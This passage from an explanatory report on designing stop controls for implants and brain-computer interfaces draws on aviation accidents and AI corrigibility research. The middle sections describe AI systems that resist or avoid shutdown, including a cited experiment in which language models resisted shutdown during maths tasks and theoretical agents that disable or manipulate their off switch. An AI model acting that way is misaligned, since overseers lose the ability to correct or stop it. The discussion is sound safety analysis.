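Both crashes involved MCAS, software that tilted the horizontal stabiliser at the tail to push the nose down when a sensor showed the nose too high relative to the airflow. *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), by Indonesia's transport safety committee (KNKT), contains the official findings on the Lion Air crash. According to the findings that AirInsight reproduces, MCAS relied on a single sensor, so one wrong reading could set it off. Pilots could move the stabiliser back with electric trim switches on the control column, but MCAS would start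 again seconds later. To stop it restarting, they had to flip two cut-out switches between the seats.

In the terms this report uses for implants, the trim switches let the pilots veto one nose-down movement at a time. The cut-out switches were closer to a full stop, because they cut power to all the electric trim, including the pilots' own, and left the crew to move the stabiliser with a hand-turned wheel. The MAX had no command that revoked the software's autonomy but kept the pilots' electric trim working. The previous generation of 737 came closer to having one, because one of its two cut-out switches disconnected only the automatic trim.

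The night before the Lion Air crash, another crew had the same fault on the same aircraft. They eventually recognised that the stabiliser was moving by itself, stopped it with the cut-out switches and flew on, adjusting it with the hand wheel. After landing, the captain reported only the problems that had shown up on his display, according to Anchorage Daily News' *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design, certification* (2019). He didn't mention the nose-down movements or that the crew had used the switches, so the maintenance engineer didn't realise how serious the fault was, and the plane took off again the next morning.

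The next crew didn't use the switches. The official contributing factors, which the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives reproduces, include multiple alerts, repeated MCAS activations and distracting exchanges with air traffic control. They also include weaknesses in manual flying and in carrying out procedures, which had already shown up in the pilots' training.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) found that the accident pilots did not respond as Boeing's safety assessment had assumed. It also found that the FAA's guidance let manufacturers make such assumptions without clear direction on how to consider several alerts at once. Aerospace America reports that the NTSB wanted tests to include every alert a pilot might face, which Boeing had not done the first time. So Boeing had a plausible procedure, but had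 not tested it with everything else that would be happening in the cockpit.

The Ethiopian crew did use the switches. By then the stabiliser was well out of position and the aircraft was flying very fast. They couldn't move the hand wheel, probably because of the force of air on the tail. Ethiopia's preliminary accident report describes two brief electric trim inputs shortly before the crash, which suggests that the crew had switched the power back on. MCAS then pushed the nose down again.

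The pilots' stop control worked as Boeing had designed it, but it also disabled the easiest way to correct what MCAS had already done. Designers of implants can avoid this problem by working out what the wearer will need in the minute after pressing stop. Someone who pauses adaptive stimulation because the current is too high needs a way to lower it, so the arrow buttons should still work while adaptation is off.

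Pilots can use the electric trim to bring the stabiliser back before they cut the power, which is another argument for stopping in stages. The wearer shouldn't have to diagnose the fault first, so one control should end the device's own decisions whatever the cause. The device should record every use of that control for the clinician, because a wearer who felt terrible at the time may leave out the most important part when reporting what happened, as the Lion Air captain did.

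### When a machine gains by waiting for permission

MCAS followed a fixed rule and did nothing to stop the pilots disconnecting it, but a system that plans ahead might try to stop them. Whatever its goal, it will usually achieve more of it while switched on, so keeping people away from the switch can help it reach that goal. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) worked out conditions under which such a system would leave the switch alone.

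In the game, a robot aims to do what is best for a human but is uncertain what that is. It can act at once without consulting the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

Take a stimulator that could make a change to its settings. With probability 0.8 the change helps the wearer, which is worth +2, and with probability 0.2 it does harm, worth −5. Switching off counts as 0. (The numbers are invented.) Acting at once is worth

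0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 5 = 0.6.

If the device waits for a wearer who always judges correctly, the helpful change goes ahead and the harmful one doesn't:

0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6.

Waiting gains 1.0 over acting, which is exactly the expected harm that the wearer prevents. Now let the wearer judge wrongly with probability *e*, whichever kind of change it is. Waiting is then worth

0.8 × 2 × (1 − *e*) − 0.2 × 5 × *e* = 1.6 − 2.6*e*.

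This is more than 0.6 only when *e* is below 1/2.6, or about 0.38. If the wearer is wrong more often than that, the device does better by going ahead without asking.

The limit falls quickly as the device becomes more confident that its change will help:

| Probability of harm | Value of acting | Value of waiting for a perfect judge | Error rate below which waiting is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.60 | 1.60 | 38% |
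| 5% | 1.65 | 1.90 | 12% |
| 1% | 1.93 | 1.98 | 2.5% |
| 0% | 2.00 | 2.00 | None |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human always chooses correctly, a robot with any real doubt about whether its action is good or bad has a positive incentive to keep its off switch. A robot with no doubt has reason to wait for the human's decision only if the human never errs. Designers can't solve this problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because a robot that is more uncertain than the evidence warrants is less useful.

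The constant error rate in the example is a harsh assumption. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a milder one, in which people make mistakes mostly when little is at stake. With one setting of their formula, the wearer would wrongly block the helpful change 12% of the time but let the harmful one through less than 1% of the time. Waiting would then be worth about 1.4, still well above 0.6.

The switch can also cause errors. Suppose the wearer judges perfectly, but the switch blocks a helpful change with probability *f* (a false stop) and fails to block a harmful one with probability *m* (a missed stop). Waiting is then worth 1.6 × (1 − *f*) − *m*, which beats acting while 1.6*f* + *m* is below 1. So an unreliable switch lowers the value of waiting in the same way as poor judgement by the wearer.

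A device shouldn't decide whether to obey a paralysed person's stop commands only by how often earlier ones were mistaken. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the child an off switch. They add that the argument wouldn't apply to an adult with a physical disability. But a device that learned only how often stop commands were mistaken couldn't tell these two passengers apart.

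The result also depends on the robot already trying to serve the human. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) calls this a difficult open problem and instead proposes a method for modifying any goal so that a system pursuing it accepts shutdown. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge another weakness, which *The Veto Variable* (2026) also discusses: the human may not be the robot's only source of information. A robot that could learn elsewhere what it would learn from the human might disable its switch, get that information, and then decide what to do. An implant measures its wearer's body all day, so it has plenty of other information. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites a result by Garber and colleagues that private information can lead even a robot that shares the human's goals to resist shutdown.

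The game is therefore a reasonable guide to when a device should ask before acting, but a poor one to whether it should obey a stop command. That command should work whatever the device calculates about its wearer, for instance through a separate safety controller that the learning software can't alter.

### Learning to avoid the stop button

A system can learn to avoid being stopped without planning to. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and learns to prefer those that bring more reward. Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, describe a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and then a person has to shut the robot down and carry it indoors, so it gets no reward. Going outside is therefore worth roughly 0.5 on average, less than the 0.6 for sorting. The robot learns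 to stay indoors, although its owner thinks the outdoor work is more important.

Orseau and Armstrong want the robot to learn as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. Whether it does depends on the learning rule. Two standard methods, Q-learning and Sarsa, both estimate the value of an action from the immediate reward plus a discounted value for what comes next:

Q-learning: reward + γ × value of the best next action

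Sarsa: reward + γ × value of the next action actually taken

Here γ is a number below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. When a person forces the next action, Sarsa includes that action in its estimate, so interruptions gradually lower the estimated value of the actions that led to them. Q-learning uses the best available action in its estimate, even when a person forces a different one. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible under certain conditions and that ordinary Sarsa isn't. A small change makes Sarsa safely interruptible, with its estimate using the action the system would have chosen by itself.

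Those conditions would be awkward in an implant. The proof covers only a finite set of situations, each of which the system can reach from any other, so it doesn't cover permanent injury. The guarantee holds only in the limit of endless learning. The button must also sometimes fail at first, with a probability that shrinks towards zero, so that the system explores enough. No wearer should have to accept a button that sometimes fails, but a device maker could let the algorithm explore in simulation and keep the stop command fully reliable when a person wears the device.

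### Systems that could plan around the button

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, considered the harder case of a system intelligent enough to think about its own off switch. They call a system corrigible if it tolerates or assists correction, doesn't deceive the people correcting it, repairs its safety measures or at least reports that they are broken, and keeps any new systems it builds correctable too. They point out that it is easy to make a simple program stop at the press of a button. It becomes harder when the system can consider disabling the button or manipulating the person who might press it. A stimulator that compares a brain signal with two thresholds is far from being able to do either.

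A technique called utility indifference removes a system's incentive to prevent or provoke the press of its shutdown button. It keeps adjusting the reward for shutting down to match the expected reward for carrying on. Suppose the expected reward for carrying on is 10. If the reward for shutting down is only 4, the system benefits from preventing the press. Raising it to 15 gives the system a reason to provoke one, perhaps by misbehaving. A fixed reward of 10 would remove both incentives only until circumstances changed the expected reward for carrying on.

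Soares and colleagues found two faults in the version they analysed. The system won't give up even a little to keep its shutdown mechanism working, because the adjustment makes up for anything it loses when shutdown goes badly. It also plans as if nobody will press the button. In their example, a coin toss earns 10 for heads and nothing for tails, so watching the toss is worth 5. But the system could build a small arm that presses its own button after tails. It values this plan at 10, because the button stays unpressed only after heads.

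They also found it hard to define shutdown. A system that controls heavy machinery on a building site could endanger people nearby if it let go of everything at once. An exoskeleton poses the same problem on a smaller scale if it shuts down while its wearer is in mid-step.

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, replied with three conditions on the system's behavior, whatever its motives. Obedience means that the system shuts down when the person asks. Vigilance means that the system ensures the person asks whenever continuing would be worse than stopping, which is easier if it keeps them well informed. Caution means that, on average, shutting down leaves the person no worse off than a neutral baseline. They included this condition because a system could otherwise escape shutdown by making itself indispensable. Carey and Everitt prove that a system meeting all three conditions does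 the person no net harm on average.

A brain stimulator can become indispensable without anyone planning it. If stopping it completely would put the wearer in intensive care, the implant may stop reliably on command and still fail the caution condition. Giving the wearer better information wouldn't change that. Pausing the implant's adaptation instead of shutting it off would avoid most of that harm.

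Other proposals suit implants less well. The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposed systems that have preferences only between courses of action of the same length, so that they gain nothing by running for longer. Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes tests in which Cullen and colleagues trained software agents this way to collect coins in simple grid worlds. The agents chose at random between short and long runs, even when a long run would have let them collect more coins. A person who needs an implant to work for years would hardly want it to be indifferent to how long it runs. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) proposes systems whose goal is to be shut down, which would be absurd in a pacemaker. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) offers proofs that a small set of goals guarantees corrigibility in a version of the off-switch game.

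Thorstad doubts the evidence shows that the shutdown problem is as hard as much of this literature suggests, at least where a catastrophe is at stake. In one experiment he discusses, Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 language models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models, all from 2025, resisted 88% to 95% of the time. Telling them to allow the shutdown reduced this to 0% and 2% in two of them, but only to 72% in the third. In a follow-up at Google DeepMind, resistance disappeared when researchers told the models exactly how to comply, or why they were being shut down. Thorstad concludes that people should make such requests clear and give reasons. A medical device should obey a stop command without being given a reason, and the command should override any instruction to finish a task.

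### A controller that learns from its wearer's overrides

The two theories lead to opposite advice for device makers about overrides. In the off-switch game, an override is evidence about what the wearer wants, whereas Orseau and Armstrong treat it as an outside event from which the system should learn nothing. The conclusions for implants are inferred from these theories, not from device trials.

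Each approach seems right for some overrides. A person with a vagus nerve stimulator might pause it every Thursday evening to sing in a choir, and on other days because the stimulation hurts. A device that treated the Thursday pauses as complaints might weaken the stimulation on Thursdays and leave the singer less protected against seizures, but one that ignored every pause would go on causing pain. The simplest remedy is probably for the handset to ask about the reason after each pause, offering "it was uncomfortable" and "I needed a break" as answers. The device would learn only from the first answer, and would learn nothing if the wearer didn't respond.

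Orseau and Armstrong note that removing interrupted histories from the training data is likely to introduce a bias of its own. Wearers may pause the device mostly when it is working badly, in which case deleting the paused periods would make the algorithm look better than it is.

There is also a risk in rewarding the controller for time in automatic mode or for fewer overrides, because it can achieve either without helping the wearer. It might learn to change the current so slowly that the wearer doesn't connect the change with feeling worse. If it could also adjust the fallback level, it might learn settings that make pausing unpleasant. A safer design would reward only the effect on symptoms and would prevent the controller from changing the stop command, the fallback level or the warnings. An override should take effect at once, but the wearer or clinician could approve any lasting change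 the algorithm learns from it before that change takes effect.

Planned pauses need different treatment because the system should prepare for them as well as not resist them. Orseau and Armstrong leave open how a system should learn when it knows someone will interrupt it at a set time, such as 2 a.m. every night. Wearers often know about a pause in advance, for a shower, a scan or a football match. An insulin pump that learned to act as if no pause would come might deliver a large correction just before one. If the wearer could enter the time of the pause, the pump could hold back some of that insulin.

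## How can someone who cannot move or speak operate a stop control?

The wearer or a helper has to operate the stop controls on brain stimulators and insulin pumps by hand. A person who can't move or speak may have only a brain-computer interface (BCI) to communicate with, and that may be the device they want to stop. Their stop command then has to go through the decoder, the software that turns brain signals into commands. If the decoder is working badly, they have more reason to stop the BCI, but their command is less likely to get through.

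Suppose someone is steering a robotic arm with a BCI when an electrode fails and the arm starts to drift towards their face. They attempt the movement that means "stop", but the decoder receives that attempt through the same faulty electrode and may mistake it for another movement or miss it. The user may then waste time trying harder because, as *Human Factors in Brain–Computer Interfaces* points out, users can't always tell whether a problem lies in how they expressed their intention or in how the system interpreted it.

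Many BCI users can still signal in some other way. Clausen, Fetz and colleagues noted in the 2017 *Science* article *Help, hope, and hype* that many participants in BCI demonstrations could have controlled the same devices with muscle activity or eye movements. A signal too slow or crude to steer an arm may still be good enough to stop it, because the system only has to recognize one command.

### Five channels

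Nann, Peekhaus and colleagues (2020) compared eye and brain commands in *Feasibility and Safety of Bilateral Hybrid EEG/EOG Brain/Neural–Machine Interaction*. Four men with tetraplegia (paralysis affecting all four limbs) and eight healthy people operated two hand exoskeletons drawn on a screen. They closed a hand by attempting or imagining a finger movement, which scalp electrodes picked up, and stopped it with a quick sideways glance, which electrodes beside the eyes picked up. In the tetraplegic group, the brain command took 1.90 seconds on average to register, while the glance stopped the hand in 0.78 seconds.

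Participants also chose which hand to use by looking to one side for more than a second, and the system recognised this choice every time. When the researchers tried to identify the choice from the brain recordings alone, they were right 51% of the time for the tetraplegic participants, when guessing would give 50%. Implanted electrodes pick up much clearer signals than scalp electrodes, so a switch that relies on an implant should do better.

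The times for eye movement and attempted hand movement below come from Nann and colleagues. The other entries are rough judgements.

| Channel | Time to stop | Common causes of error | Effort | Independent of the brain decoder? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handheld controller | Under a second if already in the hand | Out of reach, flat battery | Low | Yes |
| Residual muscle, such as a cheek or thumb | Under a second | Spasms, growing weakness | Tiring if used often | Yes, if it has its own sensor and processor |
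| Eye movement | 0.8 to 0.9 seconds | Ordinary glances, closed eyes | Low if used occasionally | Partly |
| Attempted hand movement | About 2 seconds with scalp electrodes | Poor signals, decoder faults | Needs concentration | No |
| Carer's button | Until the carer notices | Carer absent or mistaken | None | Yes |

In this system, the eye command is only partly independent of the brain command, because one amplifier and one computer handled both signals. The glance still works if the decoder misreads the brain signals, but both commands are lost if the computer freezes. A safer design would give the stop signal its own sensor and a small separate processor that can halt the motor. A timer could also halt the arm whenever commands from the main computer stop arriving.

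An attempted hand movement can serve as a neural switch, a brain signal reserved for turning something on or off. Some speech BCIs use a keyword that the user imagines saying. The switch can have its own decoder, perhaps using different electrodes from the main one. A separate decoder protects the switch against errors in the main decoder's software, but not against failure of the implant itself.

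A stop button pressed by a carer avoids these technical faults, but the carer has to know that the wearer wants to stop. A wearer who can't speak still needs a signal, such as looking up at the ceiling. The button is also useless when the wearer is alone, so it works better as a backup than as the only control.

### Stopping a robotic hand with a glance

Researchers at the University of Tübingen developed the eye-movement veto in a series of experiments. In *Enhancing brain-machine interface (BMI) control of a hand exoskeleton using electrooculography (EOG)*, Witkowski, Cortese and colleagues (2014) fitted 12 healthy volunteers with a motorised exoskeleton that closed the hand when they imagined grasping. The volunteers were asked to close the hand when they saw a green square and not to move when they saw a red one. The hand closed by more than a quarter in 46% of the red-square trials with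 brain control alone, and in 10% when the volunteers could also cancel the movement by looking fully to the left or right.

The veto had little effect on the movements people wanted. During green squares, the hand closed by 64% on average without the veto and 61% with it, a difference that was not statistically significant. But participants used their eyes to veto movements in about 61% of trials, so the veto served more as a frequent correction for a poor decoder than as an emergency stop. A red square also showed them when a movement was wrong, whereas at home they would have to notice for themselves.

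In 2016, Surjo Soekadar, who had worked on the earlier study, and colleagues tried the combination on six people with quadriplegia (tetraplegia). Grebey reports in *Hand Exoskeleton Allows Paraplegic Individuals to Eat, Drink* that the participants could sign a document, eat crisps and drink from a mug. Nann and colleagues add that the participants ate and drank in a restaurant. A University of Tübingen press release, *Neurorobotic hand exoskeleton restores grasp function to quadriplegics*, said that large clinical trials were still needed.

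In this system, the user made the same glance to release an object and to cancel a closing movement that had started by mistake. Using one signal for both is easy to learn, but if the user glances at someone across the table while holding a cup, the hand may drop it. Freezing the hand would prevent the spill, but it would be the wrong response if the hand was squeezing someone's fingers.

In the later on-screen experiment, a full closing movement took two seconds, and Nann and colleagues counted the veto as safe if it always worked within that time. The healthy participants took 0.92 seconds on average. Three of the four tetraplegic participants met the limit, but the fourth averaged 1.47 seconds and sometimes took more than two. He was also the only one who said he wouldn't use the system to control real exoskeletons. The tetraplegic participants did their veto trials in a separate run with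 only eye commands, to avoid overtaxing them. Their times might have been longer if they had also been controlling the hand.

The way commands are coded can also add delay. A glance of under a second meant "stop" and a longer one meant "change hands". If the software waits to see how long a glance lasts, it can't recognise a stop until the eyes start to return. It would be quicker to stop the hand as soon as the eyes reach the threshold, and change hands only if the glance continues.

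Researchers have kept using this veto. In 2018, Crea, Nann and colleagues tested a semi-autonomous whole-arm exoskeleton with combined eye and brain control on seven able-bodied men. In *The Berlin bimanual test for stroke survivors (BeBiT-S)*, people recovering from a stroke used sideways eye movements to stop a hand exoskeleton from closing unintentionally.

A brainstem stroke can leave a person locked in, meaning awake but almost completely paralysed. People with this condition can often blink and move their eyes up and down, but not sideways. Those who cannot look sideways would need a stop control that responds to an upward look instead of a sideways glance.

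### If there is a veto, is the user to blame for not using it?

Clausen and colleagues proposed that every semi-autonomous system linked to the brain should have some form of veto, and gave Soekadar's eye-movement veto as an example. They added that if the device injures someone and the user could have vetoed the movement, the user might be liable, much as a driver might be for failing to brake.

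Their article describes another way a user could be at fault. A person who uses a poorly controllable robot to pick up a baby may be negligent even if they can do nothing once the robot starts to go wrong, because they chose to take the risk. The article compares this person to a driver who knowingly neglects their epilepsy medication and then has a seizure at the wheel. Manufacturers would still be responsible for design and for warning users about risks.

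The argument about risky choices holds only if the user understood the risk, and a user who was never told how often the robot goes wrong can hardly have chosen to take it. The comparison with braking is weaker because a car's brakes work almost every time, while one of the four tetraplegic participants in the on-screen experiment sometimes couldn't stop the hand before it closed. If courts treated such a veto like a brake pedal, a maker could add an unreliable veto and shift blame onto the wearer. Clausen and colleagues acknowledge that safe and legal use depends on how reliable the veto signal is and when it can prevent harm.

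They suggest that the device should continuously record its own operation, to help distinguish a malfunction from misuse. To be fair to the wearer, the record should include failed attempts, such as a glance that fell just short of the threshold. They acknowledge that continuous recording invades the wearer's privacy and arguably discriminates against BCI users, since nobody collects such data on people without a BCI.

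### How a good detector can stop the device 58 times a day

A stop detector that is always on has many chances to be wrong. Suppose it decides once a second whether the wearer wants to stop, for the 16 hours a day that they are awake:

16 × 60 × 60 = 57,600 decisions.

A stop detector's specificity is the share of moments without a stop command in which it correctly does nothing. A specificity of 99.9% means one false stop in every 1,000 of these decisions. At one decision per second over a 16-hour day, that is about 58 false stops a day, or one every 17 minutes. If the wearer wants to stop the system twice a day, about 97% of all stops will be false. Reducing false stops to one a week would require a specificity of about 99.99975%.

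A short experiment can easily miss false stops. Each condition in the 2014 exoskeleton study lasted about six minutes. A detector with 99.9% specificity that makes one decision per second would have about a 70% chance of producing no false stops in that time.

The usual remedy is a dwell time, a set period that the signal must last before it counts. If the detector's errors are independent, requiring two detections in a row cuts the chance of an error from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million. But real errors often last, because a spasm or a loose electrode can disturb the signal for several seconds. The table shows what happens if 30% of false detections continue into each following second.

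| Rule | False stops a day, unrelated errors | False stops a day, lasting errors | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detection | 58 | 58 | None |
| Two in a row | 0.06 | 17 | 1 second |
| Three in a row | 0.00006 | 5 | 2 seconds |

A dwell time also makes missed stops more likely. If the detector picks up a real command in 90% of readings and a stop requires three detections in a row, the first attempt will succeed only 73% of the time. In the remaining cases, the wearer has to keep signalling.

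A two-step command protects better against lasting errors because it requires two different signals. Witkowski and colleagues suggest looking left and then right to put the BCI into sleep mode. If each signal has a false detection rate of 1 in 1,000 and the second must come within three seconds of the first, accidental pairs will occur about once every six days. This assumes the two errors are unrelated, which is doubtful for eye movements because people often look left and then right, for example before crossing a road. Giving the command takes perhaps one or two seconds.

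If the stop control requires confirmation, the device shows or plays a question after the first signal and waits for an answer. A false detection then interrupts the wearer instead of stopping the device, although 58 questions a day would be very annoying. The wait may add several seconds, and the designer has to decide what the device does if no answer comes. If it keeps running, a wearer whose signal has failed can't stop it, but if it stops, a wearer who missed the question loses its help.

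The acceptable delay depends on what the device is doing. *Control of a commercially available vehicle by a tetraplegic human* (Zou, Gamez and colleagues) describes a person with tetraplegia controlling a vehicle through a BCI. At 30 km/h, a vehicle travels about 17 metres during a two-second delay. It therefore makes sense for a system that controls movement to slow down or pause at the first signal, and to require confirmation only before switching off completely. But when the device delivers a therapy that the wearer depends on, a false stop may do more harm than a few seconds' wait.

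### Brain signals that reveal a mistake

When people see a BCI do something they didn't intend, their brain activity changes in a recognisable way, even if they give no command. Researchers have long hoped to use this response to correct errors automatically. *Augmenting intracortical brain-machine interface with neurally driven error detectors* argues that users otherwise lose time correcting errors themselves. *Online asynchronous detection of error-related potentials* (2020) tested live detection in people with spinal cord injury, using a generic classifier, which doesn't have to be trained on each new user.

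In November 2026, Paul Weger and colleagues published a study in *Nature Communications* in which such signals reversed unwanted moves in a racing game. *When a brain interface should undo a command*, a 2026 post on the blog BCI, Decoded, describes the experiment. The participants were ten people with epilepsy who already had electrodes in their brains so that doctors could locate their seizures. They changed lanes in the game by making real grasping movements, which the BCI detected from their brain activity. A second decoder checked for signs of an error during the first second after each lane change and moved the car back if it found any.

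Only two of the ten players used this correction live. For them, the detector caught about 75% of wrong lane changes and wrongly flagged about 5% of correct ones. Their combined results improved, though one player gained more than the other. Players had three to four seconds to avoid an obstacle, so a correction that came a second late could still help. These results don't show how well the method would work for a paralysed person controlling a robotic arm.

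The error signal seems to start in the anterior insula, a region folded deep inside the brain, and spread to the prefrontal cortex, according to *Insular error network enables self-correcting intracranial brain-computer interface*, which appears to be an earlier version of the same work. Most implants for movement sit in the motor cortex. Gontier, Hockeimer and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-loop error damping in human BCI using pre-error motor cortex activity*, found that errors can be detected there too. In four people with spinal cord injuries, motor cortex activity changed at least 80 milliseconds before the cursor began to move away from its target.

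Three of the four then used the detector live. When it detected an error, it slowed the cursor to 30% of its decoded speed. A false alarm therefore delayed the user a little but didn't reverse a correct movement. The benefit depended on how well the person could already control the cursor. One participant improved on every measure. Another, who had been reaching only about 37% of targets, reached more of them but didn't move any straighter. The third already reached nearly all the targets and gained less. All three found the task easier with the correction on.

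These error signals can't replace a stop command, because they come through the same implant as everything else and show that something went wrong, not that the person wants the device off. One component, the error positivity, appears when a person becomes consciously aware of an error, according to Fierce Biotech's *Study shows promise of brain interface training to aid neuropsychiatric patients*. A detector that relied on it would miss any mistake the user hadn't noticed.

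### When automatic undo does more harm than good

An automatic undo repairs some wrong actions and spoils some right ones. Let *p* be the share of actions that are wrong, *t* the share of wrong actions that the detector catches, and *f* the share of right actions that it wrongly flags. If both kinds of mistake cost the same, and undoing a wrong action always puts things right, undo helps when

*p* × *t* > (1 − *p*) × *f*.

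Take a BCI that gets 5% of its actions wrong, with a detector that catches 80% of errors and wrongly flags 5% of correct actions. Out of 100 actions, 5 are wrong and 95 are right:

Repaired: 5 × 0.80 = 4.0

Spoiled: 95 × 0.05 = 4.75

The user ends up with 5.75 wrong actions instead of 5, even though the detector catches most of the errors. Rearranging the condition gives the error rate above which undo starts to help:

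*p* > *f* / (*t* + *f*).

Here that is 0.05 / 0.85, or about 5.9%. With the racing game's detection rates, it is 6.25%. So undo becomes less useful as the main decoder improves, and a feature that helps a new user may later get in the way.

*Error encoding in human speech motor cortex* (2025) reports that a speech BCI could identify its own errors with up to 86% accuracy. If it was equally accurate for right and wrong words, it would flag 86% of the wrong words (*t* = 0.86) and 14% of the right ones (*f* = 0.14). By the same calculation, undoing the flagged words would help only if more than 14% of all words were wrong. It might be better to underline the doubtful words and let the user decide.

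Designers can also make the detector more cautious. If a stricter threshold in the earlier example lowered detection to 60% and false alarms to 2%, undo would repair 3.0 actions and spoil 1.9. Even with the original threshold, undo is worthwhile if a wrong action is at least 1.2 times as bad as undoing a right one, which is easily true of a robotic arm near someone's face.

But the formula's estimate is too high when there are more than two options. Reversing a wrong move in a two-lane game produces the right one, but deleting a wrong letter on a keyboard leaves a gap that the user still has to fill. Some actions, such as sending a message or spilling hot tea, can't be undone. BCI, Decoded also argues that the user needs a way to override an unwanted correction. Without one, the user's annoyance at a false undo might register as an error and trigger another reversal.

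### Turning the system back on

Someone who can communicate only through a brain-computer interface can't use it to turn the device back on after a full stop. One solution is a sleep mode, in which the device stops producing any movement or speech but keeps one small detector running for a wake-up command. The implant is still recording in this mode, so it isn't a full stop. A wearer who wants no recording at all has to rely on someone else to turn the device back on.

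The wake-up detector can also be wrong. At one decision a second and 99.9% specificity, it would wake the system by mistake about 29 times in an eight-hour night. Waking is usually less urgent than stopping, so the wake-up command can be longer. The system could also check for it only at set times. If it played a soft tone every 15 minutes and checked for an answer during the next five seconds, it would make 320 decisions over 16 hours instead of 57,600, with about one false wake-up every three days. The wearer may have to wait up to 15 minutes, so a separate command for calling a carer should stay on throughout.

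The prompts should not depend on a screen. A dataset from the Wyss Center in Geneva contains a year of recordings from a completely locked-in person, someone who has lost even reliable eye movement. This person learned to spell through an implant, using sounds as feedback. A written "Press to resume" would be useless to someone in this condition. If the wearer chooses a full stop, they and their carer could agree beforehand when the carer will turn the system back on and ask whether they want to keep it on.

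### When disease takes the channel away

Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) progressively destroys the nerve cells that control movement, and a person with the disease may lose the use of their hands and voice over months or years. Eye movement usually lasts longer, but it can fail too. A stop control that the person could use when the device was fitted may therefore become unusable, even if the device has no fault.

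Nann and colleagues set the threshold for detecting a glance at 70% of the size of each person's typical full eye movement. If that movement shrank by more than 30%, a typical attempt to stop the system would no longer register. The person could still visibly move their eyes, so the loss of control may be hard to notice at first. Regular recalibration would help, but lowering the threshold would also cause more ordinary glances to trigger false stops.

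A short daily test could catch the decline. The device would prompt the wearer to stop it at a safe moment, then record the time and number of attempts needed. One bad result might only mean the wearer was tired or distracted, but a steady slowdown would be a reason to change channels.

The best time to set up a new stop control is while the person can still use the old one. Someone who can still press a button could attempt the same hand movement with each press, and the software could use the presses to learn which brain activity goes with "stop". Once they can no longer press the button, there may be no reliable way to label that activity. For a while, either control should be able to stop the device.

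The signals that operate a neural switch can also deteriorate. One participant in the cursor experiment had received his implant nearly ten years earlier, and his signals had weakened. The error detector still worked for him, but Gontier and colleagues had to recalibrate it every day. This is a serious limitation for a stop control because the wearer may need it before that day's calibration. Until the detector is calibrated, a robotic arm should stay still unless the wearer has another working stop channel or a carer is within reach of the button.

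## How can a user keep a speech implant silent?

People who talk through a BCI need to be able to stop it when it works badly. They also need to be able to think a sentence without anyone hearing it, which people with working voices take for granted. This is hard to arrange because silent speech and attempted speech produce similar activity in the part of the brain where most of these implants are placed.

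### From brain activity to words

The speech motor cortex controls the lips, tongue, jaw and larynx. When someone with paralysis tries to speak, it still produces the commands for those movements, although the muscles can't carry them out properly. *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* (Kunz, Krasa and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that records from this area. Every 80 milliseconds, a neural network turns the recordings into probabilities for silence and for 39 phonemes, the sounds that make up English words. A language model then finds the most likely sequence of words, using statistics on which words tend to follow others, and other software can read the sequence aloud.

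The study had four participants, three with ALS and one who had had a brainstem stroke. They tried to say seven short words, imagined saying them, listened to them and read them silently. From half a second of brain activity per word, a simple classifier identified 97.9% of the words that a woman known as T12 tried to say and 72.6% of those she imagined saying. Guessing would be right 14.3% of the time. For another woman, T16, the classifier was more accurate when she was listening (92.1%) than when she was trying to speak (80.0%), so an implant meant for speaking can respond to someone else's voice.

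Each word had much the same pattern of activity in every case, but the pattern was weaker when the person wasn't trying to speak. In T12, the differences between imagined words were about half as large as those between attempted words. Researchers at the company Paradromics have seen a similar overlap in the first user of its new implant, according to News India Times' *She lost her voice*.

### How much silent speech a decoder can pick up

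Kunz and colleagues next asked three of the participants to say whole sentences in their heads while the BCI decoded them live. The word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the intended sentence. With a vocabulary of 50 words, the rates were 14%, 24% and 33%. For the two participants who tried a vocabulary of 125,000 words, the rates ranged from 26% to 54%. All three participants preferred inner speech to attempted speech because it took less effort and looked more natural. Users therefore have good reason to want a BCI that decodes inner speech, even though it makes privacy harder to protect.

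In those tests, the participants were silently saying sentences on purpose. To look for unprompted inner speech, the researchers had two of them count shapes of a certain colour in a crowded grid. They decoded the recordings with a language model limited to the numbers from one to twenty. The decoded numbers tended to rise during each count, by 0.48 per step for one participant and 0.33 for the other, where perfect decoding would give 1. With the ordinary large-vocabulary model, the decoder found far fewer numbers, on average 0.45 and 2.0 per trial, although each count went to at least ten.

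Nita Farahany, a law professor at Duke University, argues in Michigan Public's *These brain implants speak your mind* that safeguards for inner speech assume more control over our thinking than we may have. She says the participants couldn't stop the BCI from decoding the numbers. The experiment didn't quite show this, since nobody had asked them to try, but few people could count twenty shapes without saying the numbers to themselves.

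Free thought was much harder to decode. When the researchers asked participants to think of something like a favourite film quote, the decoder produced an average of 22 words for one person and 9 for the other. The output was mostly gibberish, and the researchers could not accurately decode complete sentences. Frank Willett, the study's senior author, told Stanford Report (2025) that anything leaking from a current BCI would probably be garbled. Garbled output can still embarrass the user, though. Even when participants tried to clear their minds, the decoder produced about five words each time.

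### The motor-intent signal

Trying to speak does leave a trace of its own. To find it, Kunz and colleagues mixed attempted and inner speech at random within the same recording period, because the electrodes' average readings drift over time and could otherwise create a false difference. They averaged the activity for all seven words during attempted speech, did the same for inner speech, and calculated

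motor-intent direction = (attempted average − inner average) ÷ distance between them.

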